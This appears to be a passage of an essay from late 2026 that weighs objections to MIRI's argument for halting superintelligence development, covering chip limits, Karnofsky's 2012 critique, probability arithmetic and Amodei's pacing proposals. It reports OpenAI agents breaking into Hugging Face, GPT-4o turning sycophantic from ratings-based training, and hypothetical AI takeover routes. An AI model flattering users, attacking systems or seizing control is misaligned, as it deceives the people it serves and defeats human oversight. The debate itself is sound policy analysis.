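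A slower pace would at least give people time to correct mistakes. Harms agrees that going slowly helps, but he expects alignment to be so hard that the extra time won't be enough. He adds that developers already see a steady trickle of warning signs, none blatant enough to make them change course. Recent events partly support him. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in the summer, and the company released GPT-6 Astra in September. Still, a company can learn from an incident without cancelling its next product, and slower progress would also give governments time to react. Of the positions that stop short of MIRI's conclusion, this seems the most defensible, provided that people use the time.

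### Expecting alignment to work, or a takeover to fail

A person can also accept that superintelligence is coming and still expect to survive it. A Lawfare review of the book argues that Yudkowsky and Soares don't settle how hard alignment is, or whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity.

Collier expects a wide range of ability levels at which AI outdoes human experts but can't take over on its own. Biologists have told her that the bioengineering in takeover stories would require many rounds of slow, real-world experiments. This is the strongest form of the bottleneck argument, but it mostly suggests a delay, because an AI that could wait, or that had people working for it, could get the experiments done.

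The blogger Bentham's Bulldog is optimistic about alignment itself. He gives a 70% chance that ordinary training will prevent catastrophic misalignment and, if it doesn't, a 70% chance that researchers will find another method that does. Together, these estimates imply a 91% chance of avoiding catastrophic misalignment. His evidence is that today's models are friendly, which he attributes to training that rewards behaviour people like.

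In a reply, Harms says that no existing AI is aligned, and that today's models mostly look friendly because they are too weak to do much harm when they go wrong. He also objects to training models towards answers that people rate highly, because this teaches them to please the raters. If slaveholders had trained an AI this way, it would have learned to argue for slavery. OpenAI's GPT-4o became sycophantic for this reason. Bentham's Bulldog conceded to him that the earlier models were harmless more because they weren't agents than because they were nice.

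Harms shows that approval is a poor stand-in for good values, but not that developers can't do better. He notes that the developers of Claude, which he considers the best-behaved model, already rely less on human ratings and more on written principles. A model that flatters its users is also very different from one that would try to kill them. The evidence from present models justifies neither 91% confidence that things will go well nor near certainty that they won't. Harms partly agrees that near certainty is unjustified. He thinks that a non-expert who finishes the book as pessimistic as its authors has made a mistake, because nobody should become extremely confident about a wild and controversial subject after reading one book. He attributes their pessimism to years of looking for solutions and finding none, which is some evidence for their view, though readers can't inspect it.

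### Objecting to the halt

Many people who take the danger seriously still oppose MIRI's policy. One reader of Human Progress's newsletter, for example, commented that new technologies are often dangerous and that the important question is whether the possibility of catastrophe justifies halting progress. The reader was appalled that Yudkowsky would have nations bomb data centres to enforce a ban, even if that raised the risk of nuclear war.

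The book proposes making it illegal to own more than eight of the most powerful chips of 2024 without international monitoring. Collier said that such policies can't work and would wreck the world economy. Harms replied that eight of these chips cost over $200,000, that hardly anyone keeps them at home, and that people could go on using the AI they already have. MIRI would also allow exceptions for supervised medical AI. So a halt needn't make most people poorer than they are today, though it would make them poorer than they might have become. Investors and suppliers would lose more now than they would have in 2025, because AI companies have grown so much since then.

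A limit on chips would become less effective as algorithms improve. If efficiency triples every year, then after five years eight chips can do what takes nearly 2,000 of them today. Governments would have to keep lowering the limit or ban research that improves algorithms. The book calls for a halt to such research, but inspectors can count chips in a data centre much more easily than they can find ideas on a laptop. However, if Gundlach and colleagues are right that most past gains in efficiency paid off only with ever larger training runs, a limit on chips would also slow the improvement of algorithms.

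Yudkowsky and Soares argue that governments could agree because no leader in China, Russia or the United States wants to die, and this shared interest has so far prevented nuclear war. The comparison makes their case look stronger than it is, because everybody knew what a hydrogen bomb would do, whereas leaders would have to be persuaded that superintelligence is lethal before it has killed anyone. MIRI describes its policy work as "very unlikely to save us" but better than the other plans it knows of. The off switch looks easier to justify, because even someone who thinks catastrophe unlikely might want governments to be able to stop AI development if evidence of danger grew.

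Some people oppose MIRI's priorities because AI is already doing harm. Internet of Bugs, in *AI Doomer Doublethink*, lists problems including psychosis linked to chatbots, disinformation, sexual images made without consent and faulty facial recognition. Harms mentions some similar problems but treats them as signs that developers can't control what they build. On that view, the two concerns have a common cause, and rules such as outside testing could help with both. But they compete for attention, and which deserves more depends on how likely extinction is. Present harms could reasonably come first if the chance is one in a million, but it is hard to see how they could if it is one in ten.

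### Objecting to MIRI itself

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, wrote the best-known critique of MIRI, then called the Singularity Institute. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Karnofsky (2012) declined to recommend the group to donors. He considered reducing the risk of human extinction a promising cause but thought the group was badly suited to it.

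MIRI hoped to design a "Friendly" AI, with goals that would make it safe to release. Karnofsky put the chance of disaster above 90% even if a hundred of the most intelligent and experienced people had checked the design, because complicated plans usually fail when nobody can test them and learn from the results. MIRI now holds much the same view. Yudkowsky and Soares think that humanity shouldn't even attempt alignment at its present level of intelligence.

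Karnofsky also proposed an alternative to agents, which are AI systems that carry out the plans they choose. He called it a tool, a system that only displays its plan, as a mapping program displays the best route without driving the car. He expected advanced AI to be a tool by default, like nearly all existing software. Yudkowsky answered that making a sufficiently advanced tool safe isn't much easier than making an agent safe. In the comments, a system administrator said that whenever one of his programs answered a question reliably, he let it act without asking him, because that saved work.

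AI companies have since done what the administrator described, first selling language models that answered questions and then turning them into agents that write and run code. Karnofsky may have been right that tools are safer, but he was wrong to expect developers to stick to them.

His third objection was that the institute's theory assumed a sudden jump to general AI. He thought more limited systems would probably change the world so much before general AI arrived that any theory written in 2012 would be useless. This objection has held up well, since today's models learned much of their good behaviour from human text and human ratings, not from a formal theory of friendliness.

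The rest of the critique concerned competence. Karnofsky saw few impressive achievements or endorsements, and no good evidence for the staff's belief that they were unusually rational. Luke Muehlhauser, then the institute's executive director, replied that the complaints were either correct or had not yet been answered clearly in writing. The institute had new managers and was changing. By July 2022 Open Philanthropy, a funder that Karnofsky went on to lead, had given MIRI more than $14.7 million.

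One can still doubt that MIRI is the right organization to pursue its mission. Its founder's predictions for specific dates failed badly, and when MIRI turned to policy in 2023, one staff member dissented on the record, arguing that it was best at research. These are reasons to give MIRI's opinion less weight and perhaps to donate elsewhere, but they don't affect whether its premises are true.

### How 95% becomes 10%

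A little arithmetic shows how somebody can be almost sure that AI will keep advancing and still think catastrophe unlikely. Suppose they give a 95% chance that AI keeps advancing, a 50% chance that the loop then sustains itself, a 40% chance that a self-sustaining loop quickly yields superintelligence, and a 50% chance that this ends in catastrophe. Then:

0.95 × 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.095

That is about 10%. The numbers are invented, and Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) notes that there is no scientific way to determine the odds of AI killing humanity. But the example shows that a person can reject MIRI's near certainty without expecting AI to stall. Bentham's Bulldog reasoned the same way with numbers he believed, multiplying the chances of failure at five stages to get 2.6%.

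Yudkowsky calls this the multiple stage fallacy, and Harms lists three ways it goes wrong. People don't update enough on the assumption that the earlier stages have happened. They forget there may be other routes to the same outcome. And they tend to give every stage a middling probability, so anyone can make an event look unlikely by dividing it into enough stages. Multiplying probabilities can also make an event look too likely. Someone who gives humanity a 99% chance of surviving each of the next hundred years, because 99% sounds safe, has implied a 63% chance of extinction within the century.

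Each of these errors could change the 10%.

| Change to the illustration | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| None | 9.5% |
| A self-sustaining loop makes quick superintelligence 70% likely, not 40% | 16.6% |
| Catastrophe is also 10% likely if AI advances without quickly reaching superintelligence | 17.1% |
| Both of these changes | 22.8% |
| Two more stages, each at 50% | 2.4% |

The most serious of these errors is omitting other routes to catastrophe. In the original illustration, there is a 76% chance of an outcome outside the chain, in which AI keeps advancing but doesn't quickly reach superintelligence. AI that advances more slowly could still take over, or help a small group do so, and MIRI's argument covers slow progress too. Multiplying the stages of a singularity gives only the chance of catastrophe *by way of* a singularity, which is easy to mistake for the whole risk.

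Even the lower figures may justify drastic action. Bentham's Bulldog calls his own estimate of 2.6% an insane risk, says it makes death by superintelligence more likely than death in a car accident, and wants the world to do much more about it. In 2012, Karnofsky objected to supporters who said that even a tiny chance of success would make the institute worth funding. He considered this a form of Pascal's Mugging, in which someone demands money in return for a tiny chance of an enormous reward. His objection has little force against a risk of one in ten.

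Whether a 10% risk justifies a halt depends on how much a halt would lower it. Cutting the risk to 5% would save about 400 million of the world's eight billion people on average, without counting later generations. But a halt could raise the risk if careful developers stopped and careless ones carried on. Anyone who accepts the 10% and opposes a halt therefore has to argue that it would fail, backfire or do more harm than it prevented, not just that catastrophe is unlikely.

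### Doubting the singularity and still wanting a halt

The opposite combination is just as consistent. Someone might think that r is below 1, the loop will fade, and human engineers will take until the 2050s to build superintelligence. If they also accept that nobody can control such a system and that the first failure is final, they have strong reason to want a halt. They would also have more time to negotiate one, though governments would have to maintain it for longer.

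Harms thinks an explosion is at least somewhat likely, but he says that catastrophe would remain the most likely outcome even if progress were slow. He also mentions dangers that don't require a single dominant AI, such as people gradually losing influence as they hand more and more decisions to machines. Collier rejects the book's certainty and thinks its case depends on a sharp break, yet she would agree that there is an "unacceptably high chance we might all die".

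Newport considers superintelligence a fairy tale, but he still wants somebody to intervene against OpenAI and Anthropic because he thinks that believing in it makes them reckless. He blames that belief for the experiments that led to the Hugging Face attack. He isn't asking for a global halt and says that other AI research should continue. But his policy and MIRI's would restrain the same companies, even though he thinks they can't build superintelligence and MIRI fears they might.

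### Amodei's six-week delay

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, takes self-improvement much more seriously than Newport does but still rejects a halt. In September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI companies must slow down so that risk prevention can keep up. On 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build it first, its benefits are so great, and he believes that people can build it safely. Karnofsky thanked Amodei in 2012 for reviewing a draft of the critique, which doesn't mean that Amodei agreed with it.

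*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's announcement that Anthropic has delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Anthropic wants to use the time mainly to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment. Amodei says that no incident prompted the decision, and that six weeks is a lot in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

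The delay is costly for Anthropic but probably does little to slow AI. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) estimates that it postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two or three days, though he suspects the true figure is slightly higher. The effect is small because research continues during the delay, so the next training run can start with better methods.

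Amodei also suggests a law that would affect the feedback loop more directly, by making companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve later ones. He thinks AI may soon be able to build its successors with no human involvement, and that any company would be wrong to let it. In Ord's terms, the wait sets a minimum generation time. A loop that can't run faster than once every 60 days can't reach a mathematical singularity, although AI's capabilities could still grow very quickly. Lifland estimates that such a law would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and AI that can do nearly all office work by three and a half to five months. Anthropic has begun with a voluntary wait of 14 days, which he expects to achieve more than the pretraining delay if the company keeps it up.

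Lifland shares much of Amodei's forecast but draws a conclusion closer to MIRI's. He wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible and try very hard to reach an agreement with China. If China refused, he would want the United States to resume as slowly as it could without losing the race. He thinks making superintelligence safe will take many years of slower progress, far more than America's lead over China allows. Amodei thinks the right choices can make the risks "very small", but Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts this without arguing for it. Another reason to want an argument is that Amodei runs a company that would lose most of its business in a halt.

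He says that Anthropic would stop if it believed that nobody could build AI safely. So he disagrees with MIRI mostly about alignment and China, and much less about whether AI will soon be able to improve itself.
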